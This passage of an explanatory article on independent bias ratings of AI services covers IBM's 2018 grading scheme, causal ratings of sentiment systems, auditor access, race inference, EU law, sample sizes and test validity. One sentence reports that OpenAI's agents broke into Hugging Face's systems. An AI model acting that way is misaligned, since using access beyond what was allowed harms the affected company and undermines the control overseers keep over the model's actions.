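The middle grade has a similar flaw. A translator that turned every pronoun into "it" would pass the first step because its output would differ from the skewed references, but it would fail the second because its output would also differ from the balanced reference. It would therefore get the same grade as a perfect translator. This may have happened with Arabic, where both translators lost the genders in the published example and both received the middle grade.

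Compensation makes more sense for some services than for others. An image search that returns a balanced set of engineers' pictures from a skewed collection may be doing what its users want, but a translation service that changes the sex of the person in a sentence has made a mistake. The patent application nevertheless assumes that the definition of bias can depend on the type of input, such as text or images, and not on the service's task. This makes it easier to combine grades from different services, but it also means that a mistranslation can count as fair.

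### Combining the grades of chained services

Developers often build an application by feeding one service's output into another. Srivastava and Rossi give the example of an application that captions a photograph and then scores the caption's sentiment. They wanted a rater to be able to work out the grade of the whole chain from the grades of its parts, without testing every combination.

| First service | Second is biased | Second is data-sensitive biased | Second is unbiased compensating |
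|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Any grade: test the chain | Biased | Unbiased compensating |
| Data-sensitive biased | Biased | Data-sensitive biased | Unbiased compensating |
| Unbiased compensating | Biased | Data-sensitive biased | Unbiased compensating |

The last service in a sequence usually determines whether the final output is biased. If that service compensates for bias, it corrects any biased data it receives, but if it is biased, it skews balanced data.

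The table can't show how two biased services will behave together, because their skews may add up or cancel out. The grading procedure also stops testing a biased service after the first step, so nobody has checked how the second service behaves when it receives skewed data, which is what the first service sends it.

One entry in the published table contradicts the definitions. A compensating service turns skewed data into balanced data. If a data-sensitive service comes next, it receives balanced data and, by definition, returns balanced output. The pair should get the top grade, but the table gives it the middle one. Srivastava and colleagues reprinted the entry unchanged in 2023.

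Even a corrected table would need strong assumptions:

- Both grades must concern the same attribute and use the same definition of bias.
- The first service's output must resemble the data on which the rater tested the second. A service that can balance short sentences about florists may fail on long captions.
- The skew passed along must be of a kind that the rater tried. A service that repairs a 90/10 split need not repair a 60/40 one.
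- The individual grades must be right, since the table carries any error forward.

The captioning example doesn't fit the first of these well, because "balanced output" has to mean something different at each end of the chain. Pronouns can be counted in a caption but not in a sentiment score.

### The causal successor

*Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens*, by Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta (2023), introduced a different method for services that return a score. Sentiment analysis software scores how positive or negative a text is, which helps companies sort customer feedback. It should give "I made this boy feel grim" and "I made this girl feel grim" the same score.

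The method starts from a causal diagram with three kinds of arrow. The first shows the emotion word affecting the sentiment score, as it should. The second shows gender or race affecting the score, which would be bias, so the rater tests for it. The third shows gender or race affecting the emotion word, which happens only in some data. For example, if a company's feedback about women contains more negative words, gender influences both the input and the score. Statisticians then call gender a confounder, because a simple comparison mixes its effect with the effect of the words.

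Lakkaraju and colleagues filled sentence templates with four emotion words and with people of different genders, and used names such as Adam and Alonzo as a proxy for race. They built 16 datasets, some with a confounder and some without. They then tested five systems:

- TextBlob, which relies on a list of words with sentiment scores.
- Two neural networks that they trained themselves, one based on a design called GRU and the other on the language model DistilBERT.
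- A dummy that gives random scores.
- A dummy that gives +1 to every sentence about a female and −1 to everything else.

### The weighted rejection score

For data without a confounder, the rater compares the average scores of two groups with a t-test, which also checks whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. The rater does this at three confidence levels and adds a weight for each level at which the gap is significant: 1 at 95%, 0.8 at 70% and 0.6 at 60%. A gap significant at all three levels adds 2.4. The total over all comparisons is the weighted rejection score.

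The two lower levels let in a lot of noise. Imagine a fair system whose scores vary for reasons unrelated to gender. By chance alone, it will show a "significant" gap 5% of the time at the first level, 30% at the second and 40% at the third. Its expected score per comparison is

0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.53.

Most of that comes from the two weaker tests. The main gender test compared men, women and people of undisclosed gender on five sets of emotion words, which makes 15 comparisons. A fair but noisy system would therefore total about 8 on average, while a system that gives every group identical scores, as TextBlob did, gets zero. The score therefore penalises noise as well as unfairness, and it grows with the number of comparisons.

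The random dummy, which is fair by construction, scored only 0.6 or 1.9 on this test, depending on whether its output was rounded. Luck may have kept these scores low, but the published tables also seem to use stricter thresholds than the stated ones. They list a t-value of 1.27 as insignificant even at 60% confidence, although an ordinary two-sided test would count anything above about 0.9 as significant at that level unless the sample was tiny. The totals don't quite fit the stated weights either. The deliberately biased dummy had ten gaps that were significant at every level, which should add up to 24. Its published score of 23 implies a middle weight of 0.7.

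### Backdoor adjustment and the deconfounding estimate

Where gender affects the choice of emotion words, the rater needs to separate the two influences. Backdoor adjustment does this by asking what the average score would be if every emotion word appeared with the same mix of people. For an emotion word X, a score Y and a protected attribute Z,

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z), summed over the values of Z.

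The "do" means that someone sets the emotion word deliberately instead of observing it. The deconfounding impact estimate is the percentage by which the average score changes after this adjustment.

The dummy that favours females scores sentences about women +1 and all others −1. Suppose it rates 100 sentences each about men, women and people of undisclosed gender. Positive words appear in 90 of the sentences about men, 10 of those about women and 50 of the rest, and the other sentences have negative words. Of the 150 positive sentences, 10 are about women, so the average score is (10 − 140)/150 = −0.87. With each group weighted equally, the average becomes (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33, a change of 62%. For the negative sentences, the average moves from +0.20 to −0.33, a change of 267%, which the method keeps because it is the larger of the two.

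Lakkaraju and colleagues ran each test twice, first on the systems' original scores and then on the scores rounded to a few categories. They then ranked the systems and split the ranking into three grades, where 1 is the least biased. In each cell below, the first figure is for the rounded scores and the second is for the original scores.

| System | Rejection score, gender | Rejection score, race | Deconfounding estimate, gender | Overall grade |
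|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0% / 76% | 1 / 1 |
| DistilBERT-based | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0% / 84% | 1 / 1 |
| GRU-based | 2.6 / 0.6 | 3.8 / 0 | Undefined / 43% | 2 / 1 |
| Random dummy | 0.6 / 1.9 | 5.2 / 7.2 | 11% / 71% | 2 / 2 |
| Biased dummy | 23 / 23 | 23 / 23 | 129% / 129% | 3 / 3 |

The method identifies the blatantly biased system every time, and it detects that rounding changes how the GRU-based system treats the groups. Several other figures are harder to accept.

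The biased dummy scored 23 for race although it ignores race. In the test data, the sentences that hid a person's race also hid their gender. The dummy gave all of those sentences −1, while the named people included women, who got +1. Comparing named with unnamed people therefore reflected the effect of gender. The dummy showed no gap between European and African-American names. A buyer who saw only the total would conclude that the system was as biased by race as by gender.

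The deconfounding estimate fails when the original average is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. In one dataset with both gender and race as confounders, the GRU-based system's rounded average for negative words moved from 0 to 0.03. The percentage change is undefined, and Lakkaraju and colleagues assign the worst grade in such cases as a precaution. On that group of datasets, the system received the same rating as the biased dummy.

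The high figures for TextBlob and DistilBERT look like calculation errors. In one dataset, the DistilBERT-based system gave sentences with negative words an average score of −1, the lowest possible, so each must have scored −1. Reweighting the sentences can't change that average, but the published adjusted figure is −0.16, which produces the 84%. TextBlob's 76% arises the same way. Without these entries, the two systems would look as unbiased on this measure as they do on the others.

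### The work of 2025 and 2026

The group, now based mainly at the University of South Carolina, has extended the method to new test data and to systems beyond sentiment analysis. In *The Effect of Human v/s Synthetic Test Data and Round-tripping on Assessment*, Lakkaraju, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested the sentiment systems on real chats as well as on the templates. In *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness*, Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that forecast quantities over time, which investors and analysts use.

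A web tool called ARC combines this work (Lakkaraju, Valluru and colleagues, 2026). It covers credit decisions, sentiment analysis, team recommendations and share-price forecasts, and users can also upload their own data. In a test on a German credit dataset already known for gender and age bias, the tool found both a direct gap between groups and confounding. Its causal diagram is fixed in advance, so it would miss any confounder the diagram leaves out.

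The aim has also shifted from bias to robustness, which means that irrelevant changes in the input should not change a model's output much. In the share-price task, the "protected attributes" are a company and its industry, so a good robustness grade may help an investor but does not show how the model treats people.

Rating chained services remains an unsolved problem. Lakkaraju (2025), in *Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens*, lists deriving a chain's score from those of its components as future work. Lakkaraju, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *Rating Composite AI Models for Robustness Through Probabilistic Planning*, state that robustness is not compositional, meaning that a chain of individually robust models can be less reliable than its parts. They cite earlier work showing that the same can happen with fairness.

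Their alternative is to run whole chains on samples of data. A program learns by trial and error which model to use at each stage, with penalties for cost and for gaps between groups. In one experiment, it could translate chat messages into Spanish or Danish and back, or leave them unchanged, before choosing a sentiment system. On 3,543 messages from a tutoring program, it chose TextBlob without translation 93% of the time. The average rejection score was 0.03, compared with 0.23 for models picked at random. This method requires access to every component and many test runs, which the 2018 table was meant to avoid.

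The 2026 experiment also redefines the deconfounding estimate as the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted effects, so division by zero can no longer occur. The rejection score keeps its three confidence levels and its weights, so it is still sensitive to chance.

### What IBM actually released

IBM's rating method tests a service from outside, whereas developers run the company's free toolkit, AI Fairness 360, on their own models. IBM launched the toolkit and a cloud service for detecting bias in September 2018, according to VentureBeat's *IBM announces cloud service to help businesses detect and mitigate AI bias* (2018). The toolkit offers more than 70 fairness measures and 10 methods for reducing bias, as IBM's *Tackling bias in AI* explains. A rater could use the same code, but a provider can also try dozens of measures and publish the most flattering result.

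The cloud service monitors a customer's model as it makes decisions and recommends data to add when it detects bias, according to Computer Weekly's *IBM open source ‘anti-bias’ AI tool to combat racist robot fear factor*. It also keeps accuracy and fairness records that a customer can retrieve for regulators, as MC Press Online's *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI* reports. In December 2018 IBM released AI OpenScale, a platform that shows businesses how their models reach decisions (SiliconANGLE, 2018). FactSheets, the voluntary declarations that other IBM researchers proposed that summer, also come from the supplier.

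| IBM's work | Who runs the test | On what | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating method (2018) | An independent agency, as proposed | Other companies' services | Anyone browsing a catalogue of services |
| AI Fairness 360 | The developer | Its own models | Whoever the developer chooses |
| Cloud service and AI OpenScale | The customer | Its own models in use | The customer, and regulators if needed |
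| FactSheets | The supplier | Its own service | Customers |

These tools let a developer examine the training data, find the source of a gap and try a repair before release, which a black-box test doesn't allow.

IBM does not appear to have ever run a public rating service, but it continued to develop the idea. Srivastava and Rossi published a longer version in IBM's research journal in 2019, and the company received a patent in 2020 for *Generating representative unstructured data to test artificial intelligence services for bias* (Mojsilovic, Rossi and Srivastava, 2020). In 2023, Srivastava and colleagues, one of them still at IBM, described independent ratings as a vision, with open problems that included what the labels should mean.

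IBM would also have been an awkward choice to run such a service, because the proposed agency had to be independent of sellers and IBM sold AI itself. An IBM rating agency would have had to grade IBM's own products alongside those of competitors such as Google. Fortune (2018) noted that IBM's facial-recognition software was among the products that the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini had examined for bias.

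## Obtaining access, data and enough cases

Srivastava and Rossi could test two translation services without special permission because both accepted text from outsiders. A hiring tool usually runs behind an employer's login. The rater has to ask the provider or deployer for access, applications to run through the tool, and the applicants' sex and race. Even if both companies cooperate, they may have too few applicants for the rater to judge whether the tool is biased.

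### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare black-box access with two deeper kinds.

| Access | What the rater gets | What it can establish | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of its choice | How outcomes differ between groups in the test | Why they differ |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal calculations, and the ability to retrain it | What information the model holds, and which inputs make it fail | Why the developers built it that way |
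| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and help from staff | Where a bias may have come from, and what the provider did about it | How the finished model behaves |

They argue against relying on black-box access, first because a rater can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. It has to guess which ones matter, and it misses rare failures. It also can't test the parts of a product separately, so a filter on the output may hide a biased model. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to suit it, although a rater can make this harder by keeping its test data secret.

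With white-box access, a rater can train a small classifier to look for a particular fact in the model's internal calculations. If no such classifier could recover an applicant's sex, that would be better evidence of equal treatment than any number of test applications. Recovering it wouldn't prove unequal treatment, since a model may encode sex without using it. The rater can learn where to look from documents and staff. For example, if an unrepresentative group labelled the training data, the model may have learned their prejudices.

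Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any audit needs at least black-box access. The same training data can produce many different models, so a rater who sees only the data can't tell how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, so they disagree less with Casper and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) suggests that the right level of access depends on the question. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups' average predictions, then trained neural networks to act as auditors and estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. For all but the smallest auditor networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the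 classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect when the gap is a difference between average outputs.

In a second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Auditors with full access to the internal layers scored about 0.7 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were toy classifiers with five inputs, so the figures won't carry over to a commercial hiring tool. But the experiment weakens Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice, because they match only if the provider connects the rater to the real system.

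A rater can also ask for more detailed outputs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes access to decisions, to scores and to the raw numbers from which a model calculates its scores. For a hiring tool, scores are especially useful because the rater can work out the impact ratio at any cut-off an employer might choose. Sharing scores also reveals far less about the provider's model than opening the model would.

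### Why providers limit access

Providers worry that giving auditors access will compromise trade secrets, privacy and security. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Casper and colleagues add that providers may also fear an audit will expose poor performance or careless risk management, damaging the company's reputation and possibly making it legally liable.

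Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks. A provider can let the rater run analyses on its servers without copying the model, and the rater could first develop those analyses on a mock version. It can host the rater in a secure room, much as nuclear plants host international inspectors. Or it can rely on confidentiality contracts and professional rules, as companies do with financial auditors. They also note that AI companies regularly recruit from one another, so a provider's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than an auditor.

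Working on site doesn't guarantee useful access, though. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions, but they could not query the main model involved. Raters should therefore state what they asked for and what the provider refused.

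### Where the test cases come from

| Source | Main advantage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Real applicants and real use | People who never applied, how rejected applicants would have performed, and recent changes |
| Live decisions | The current version, and what managers do with its advice | The same people, and any outcomes that take months to appear |
| Purpose-built test cases | The rater controls every detail and can run thousands | The real mix of applicants |
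| Synthetic records, which a computer generates from patterns in real data | Many cases without exposing real people | Whatever the original data or the generator missed |

Suppose an advert for warehouse jobs draws applications from 200 men and 25 women, although equal numbers of men and women nearby could do the work. A tool that selects both at the same rate gets a perfect impact ratio but still shortlists eight men for every woman. The rater would have to examine the advert and who saw it to find the problem.

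Missing outcomes limit which fairness measures a rater can calculate. An employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them. If it hires everyone the tool selects, a rater can calculate precision, the share of selected people who turn out to be qualified. The rater can't calculate the true positive rate, the share of qualified people the tool selects, because nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants were qualified. The employer could hire some rejected applicants at random to find out, but few employers would agree to that. Many raters will have to use someone's opinion of who was qualified, which may be biased in the same way as the tool.

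Purpose-built cases avoid some of this because the rater decides who is qualified. The rater can submit two applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores. But the size of any average gap depends on the applications the rater invented. Synthetic records have a similar weakness. If a generator is trained on the records of 25 women and produces 1,000 more, the added records contain no new information about women.

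According to Cen and Alur, New York City's rules for hiring tools require audits to use data from past decisions. Auditors may use other test data only when there are too few past decisions, and they must explain how they obtained it. Employers can leave out certain periods if they disclose this. For tests that send cases to a live system, Huang and Hooker's *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends submitting all the cases within a short time and recording the version, in case the provider updates the model during the test.

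### When nobody recorded sex or race

The simplest way to learn which groups applicants belong to is to ask them, but some won't answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Broad categories on the form can also hide bias. IBM's *Standards for protecting at-risk groups in AI bias auditing* (2022) gives the example of an audit that compares people over and under 40, which could miss bias against children under 12.

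Sometimes the law forbids the question. American lenders generally may not ask about race for loans other than mortgages, whereas mortgage lenders must collect it, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain. Regulators and lenders have therefore inferred race from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

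P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a certain area is home to twice as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The weights are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the chance that someone with that surname who lives in the area is Black is 0.8/1.4, or 57%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false wherever relatives live near one another.

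Xin and colleagues tested a version of BISG that also uses first names. Of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, it labelled 81% correctly. But it labelled 32% of the Black voters as white, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were white. *STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15% for BISG in Florida and cites research showing that BISG often mislabels minorities in affluent areas as white.

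Such errors usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. If a tool selected 36% of Black applicants and 45% of everyone else, the true impact ratio would be 0.80. With error rates like North Carolina's, the selection rates for people labelled Black and white would be about 38% and 44%, a ratio of 0.87. This assumes that mislabelled applicants have the same chance of selection as others of their actual race.

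Inferring people's race can make a measured gap larger than the real one. Xin and colleagues found that Black voters faced car insurance premiums averaging $2.66 a month more than white voters. Misclassifying some voters mixes the two groups, which alone would have cut the estimate to $1.71. But the estimate with inferred race was $3.42, because the method's mistakes depend on where people live, and so do premiums. Their data probably exaggerate this effect, because they assigned each voter an average premium by postcode, age and sex. Still, a rater can't assume that inferred race will understate a gap. New York City's rules avoid the problem by banning inferred data, but this excludes everyone whose group is unknown.

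### What European law allows

EU data protection law gives special protection to data on matters such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Since July 2026, *Article 4a* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Deployers, and providers of other AI systems, may do so for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added the article, explains that deployers can cause such biases too. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but the Parliament and the member states tightened it.

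The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must also restrict reuse, control and document who has access, record its reasons for using the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

Another condition, that no other party may receive or access the data, complicates independent ratings. The article names providers and deployers but not outside raters. Under a cautious arrangement, the rater would write the test, and the provider would run it and share only group totals. The rater would then depend on the provider to run the test honestly. Sex and age are not on the list of specially protected data, so comparing men and women raises fewer difficulties than comparing people by ethnicity or disability.

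### How many cases are enough

In the warehouse example, if the tool selects 90 of the 200 men and 9 of the 25 women, the selection rates are 45% and 36%. The impact ratio is 0.80, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. If the tool selected one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.71.

As a description of those 225 decisions, 0.80 is exact. A buyer, however, wants to know how the tool will treat the next applicants, and for that purpose these 225 are a sample. The usual approximation for the uncertainty works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

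√(1/9 − 1/25 + 1/90 − 1/200) = 0.278.

Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 1.38. The data are compatible both with a tool that selects women at half the rate of men and with one that favours women. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would still run from 0.67 to 0.95.

Small groups also produce false alarms. If a perfectly fair tool selects 45% of all applicants, a group of 10 will fall below four-fifths of that rate 27% of the time by chance. The figure is 13% for a group of 25 and about 0.2% for a group of 250.

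Combining sex and race makes the groups smaller still. Suppose the 200 men include 150 white men, of whom the tool selects 68, and the 25 women include 10 Black women, of whom it selects 3. The impact ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.66, with an interval of 0.25 to 1.73. One more selection would raise it to 0.88. Yet a rater who skips the comparison could miss a tool that treats Black women badly while its averages for women and for Black applicants look acceptable. Ferrara suggests calculating the smallest gap detectable in a group of a given size, and using a separate statistical method for small groups. The rater can then report that it has too little data about Black women instead of giving a pass or a fail for that group.

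### Why "no significant difference" does not show fairness

A conventional significance test starts by assuming that the tool treats the groups equally, then checks whether the data contradict this. In the warehouse example they don't, because the interval includes 1, so a careless rater would report finding no significant difference. But if the tool's true ratio were 0.80, a test of this size would detect the gap only about one time in eight. New York City's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify which assumption the auditor should test. Cen and Alur object that no amount of data can confirm the starting assumption with statistical significance.

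A rater's starting assumption also determines who has a reason to supply evidence. Cen and Alur argue that if a rater presumes a tool is fair until the data prove otherwise, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible.

A result can also miss significance because the rater used the wrong formula. Huang and Hooker reanalysed car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, looking for pricing factors that stood in for race. The check compares a factor's apparent effect on price before and after adding race to the analysis. The standard formula overstates the uncertainty because it treats these as two independent measurements, although both come from the same quotes. It flagged none of the companies. The corrected formula showed a significant shift at all 34, and at 16 the shift also exceeded the 10% minimum that Huang and Hooker set. They present this as an illustration,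 not a verdict on the companies, because the data covered postcodes and a single driver profile.

### Putting the burden of proof on the provider

Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption by presuming that the gap is at least as large as a tolerance. The rater fixes this tolerance before seeing the data, as the draft European standard prEN 18283 also requires. The system passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller than the tolerance. Drug regulators use equivalence testing to check that two medicines work alike, and Huang and Hooker apply it to fairness.

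For an impact ratio limit of 0.80, the tolerance runs from 0.80 to 1.25, so that neither group's rate falls below four-fifths of the other's. To limit the risk of wrongly passing a system at the limit to 5%, the rater calculates a 90% interval. The system passes if the whole interval is inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

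| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalence verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 200 | 9 of 25 | 0.80 | No | 0.51–1.26 | Insufficient information |
| 900 of 2,000 | 90 of 250 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.69–0.92 | Insufficient information |
| 900 of 2,000 | 110 of 250 | 0.98 | No | 0.86–1.11 | Pass |
| 900 of 2,000 | 60 of 250 | 0.53 | Yes | 0.44–0.64 | Fail |
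| 45,000 of 100,000 | 44,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | Yes | 0.97–0.99 | Pass |

The last row shows that significance tests also have the opposite fault. With enough data, even a gap of one percentage point is statistically significant, though few people would reject a tool because of it.

Under this rule, a provider with a fair system gains by supplying more data, but small deployers may never have enough. With 200 men and 25 women, even identical selection rates would give an interval of 0.68 to 1.47, too wide to pass. A perfectly fair tool would need about 1,900 male and 240 female applicants for an 80% chance of passing. A tool with a true ratio of 0.90 would need about 5,800 and 720 for the same chance. Employers that use the same version and cut-off for similar jobs could pool their applicants, though the pooled result could hide a problem at one employer.

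A system's failure to earn a pass is not evidence of discrimination either. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the main danger is a false accusation, from screening for one, where the main danger is missing an emerging problem. A rater should therefore have strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance before publishing a "fail", but it can act on much weaker evidence when choosing which systems to examine further.

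## Checking that the test measures unfairness

A rater can collect plenty of cases, run a strict equivalence test and still give a system the wrong grade, because the bias test may measure something other than the unfairness that matters. Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and more data doesn't improve it. A translation test with a million sentences about florists would be very precise, but it wouldn't measure how a hiring tool ranks applicants.

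Social scientists have long had this problem with ideas such as intelligence and social class, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied social scientists' methods to algorithms that make decisions about people. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extended them to generative AI, which produces text or images.

### From an idea to a number

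Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. A rater starts with a broad idea, narrows it to a precise definition, builds a test from the definition and uses the test to produce scores. Mistakes can enter at every level, as in this invented rating of a hiring tool.

| Level | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broad idea | The tool treats women unfairly | People mean different things by "unfairly" |
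| Definition | Qualified women are less likely than qualified men to get an interview | It leaves out women who never saw the advert |
| Test | Run 2,000 past applications through the tool, using recruiters' opinions of who was qualified | The recruiters may have underrated women |
| Score | Men's true positive rate minus women's, averaged over all jobs | A gap against women in one job can cancel out a gap against men in another |

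Test makers often don't define precisely what they are trying to measure. Wallach and colleagues criticise StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, for relying on only a loose description of a stereotype. The crowdworkers involved had to use their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and may have disagreed about, for example, whether a true generalisation counts as one.

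A more careful tester who wanted to measure text that demeans social groups would choose the groups and then list the patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. People from those groups can object to the list before anyone builds the test. Disabled people, for example, might point out that the list should include calling them "inspirational". That objection would be much harder to raise once the test is finished software that outputs a number.

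A separate definition also makes it easier to see what people are disagreeing about. Jacobs and Wallach argue that seemingly technical disputes over fairness measures are really about values, and that people should argue about those values openly. Evidence can settle whether the recruiters' labels were accurate, but not whether fairness requires equal error rates or equal selection rates.

An American healthcare tool shows how a test can miss unfairness by measuring the wrong thing. The tool was supposed to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Its developers took these to be the patients with the greatest needs, and used future costs as a stand-in for needs. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. Jacobs and Wallach report that, in an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, only 18% of the patients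 the tool selected were Black. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in how healthy they were. A rater who only compared predicted with actual costs could easily have passed the tool.

### Coverage, agreement and prediction

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence for validity, some of which overlap. A rater can address most of them by asking whether the test covers the harm, whether its results agree with other tests of that harm, and whether they predict what happens when the system is used.

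A test covers a harm if it measures everything in the harm's definition and nothing else. IBM's 2018 method does not meet this standard, because a translation system could earn the top grade only by changing the sex of people in the text. The people a system affects are often best placed to notice what a test leaves out.

If two tests of sex bias rank the same ten hiring tools in opposite orders, either the tests use different definitions of bias or at least one measures something else. But two tests may also agree because they have the same flaw. For example, Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS's scores to match those of other tools that use arrests as a record of crimes, even though police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders. So a rater should also check that a test's scores don't closely follow something unrelated to bias, such as how well a model reads.

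To check whether its scores predict unfairness in use, a rater could score eight hiring tools, wait six months, and compare the tools' ranking by score with their ranking by the actual gap in interview rates between groups. With only eight tools, the correlation between the two rankings would have to reach about 0.74, on a scale from −1 to 1, to be unlikely to be due to chance. Few raters will have access to even eight deployed tools.

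These checks are useful only if the test gives consistent results when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a rater should run each prompt several times.

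### Real conversations and template sentences

The South Carolina researchers who rated sentiment systems first used sentences built from templates. Lakkaraju, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Human v/s Synthetic Test Data and Round-tripping*, asked whether the results would hold for text from real conversations. They tested the same five systems on two sets of chatbot conversations:

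- **Rubik's Cube:** 18 people used a chatbot that taught them to solve part of the puzzle. Nine were men, eight were women and one preferred not to say. The researchers left out the last conversation.
- **University services:** 31 graduate students from one research lab asked a chatbot about matters such as housing and fees.

The messages rarely revealed the writer's gender, so the researchers added "Hey boy", "Hey girl" or just "Hey" to each one. In the Rubik's Cube set, the greeting matched the person's gender. In the university set, nobody had recorded gender, so the researchers assigned a greeting to each conversation. People in the Rubik's Cube study typed only about one and a half words at a time, so the greeting was often longer than the message.

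The weighted rejection scores for gender were as follows. A higher score is supposed to mean more bias.

| System | Template sentences (15 comparisons) | Rubik's Cube messages (1 comparison) | University messages (3 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| DistilBERT-based | 0 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| GRU-based | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Random dummy | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Biased dummy | 23 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

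Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that sentiment systems show more bias on human text than on synthetic text. The three ordinary systems did get much higher bias scores on the university messages, even though that test had fewer comparisons. But gender may not be the reason, because the "boy" and "girl" messages came from different students writing about different things, whereas the template data uses the same sentence with each word.

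TextBlob's result suggests that this mattered. TextBlob looks words up in a list, and swapping "boy" for "girl" in the template sentences made no difference to its scores. Its large gap on the university messages therefore almost certainly came from the rest of the text. Three human annotators found no difference in sentiment between the groups, so TextBlob was probably misjudging some students' wording, which is an error but not a gender bias. The researchers could have separated this kind of error from gender bias by running every message three times, once with each greeting.

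The significance test also treats each message as independent evidence, but all the "Hey girl" messages came from just ten conversations, so one student with an unusual style could shift the result.

The two dummies are a useful check because their bias is known in advance. The biased dummy should always come out worst. On the university messages it got a middling grade, while TextBlob and the DistilBERT-based system got the worst one. The score is the number of significant gaps, regardless of their size. The biased dummy treats males and people of undisclosed gender alike, so it can show a gap in only two of the three comparisons. On the Rubik's Cube messages, the random dummy and the biased dummy both got the worst grade.

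The researchers also translated the text into Spanish or Danish and back before scoring it. They report that this cut bias by up to 68% in the conversations and increased it in the synthetic data. The 68% is the drop in the GRU-based system's score on the university chatbot's replies, from 5.9 to 1.9, after translation into Danish and back. The same system's score on the students' messages stayed at 4.6.

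In the synthetic data, the same system's gender score rose from 0.6 to 1.8 with Danish and 5.8 with Spanish, while the DistilBERT-based system's score stayed at zero. The random dummy's score rose from 1.9 to 4.5 with Danish and fell to 1.3 with Spanish, although translation can't make random numbers more or less fair. Chance alone can therefore move a score by a few points. The study is a good reason for raters to try real text as well as templates, but it is weak evidence that real text reveals more gender bias or that translation reduces it.

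### How BBQ tests a language model

A sentiment system does one job, so a rater knows what kind of output to examine, but a general-purpose language model, the technology behind chatbots, can sort CVs for one customer and write children's stories for another. Many developers test such models with general questions about social groups. The best known of these tests is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote it by hand around stereotypes documented in the United States.

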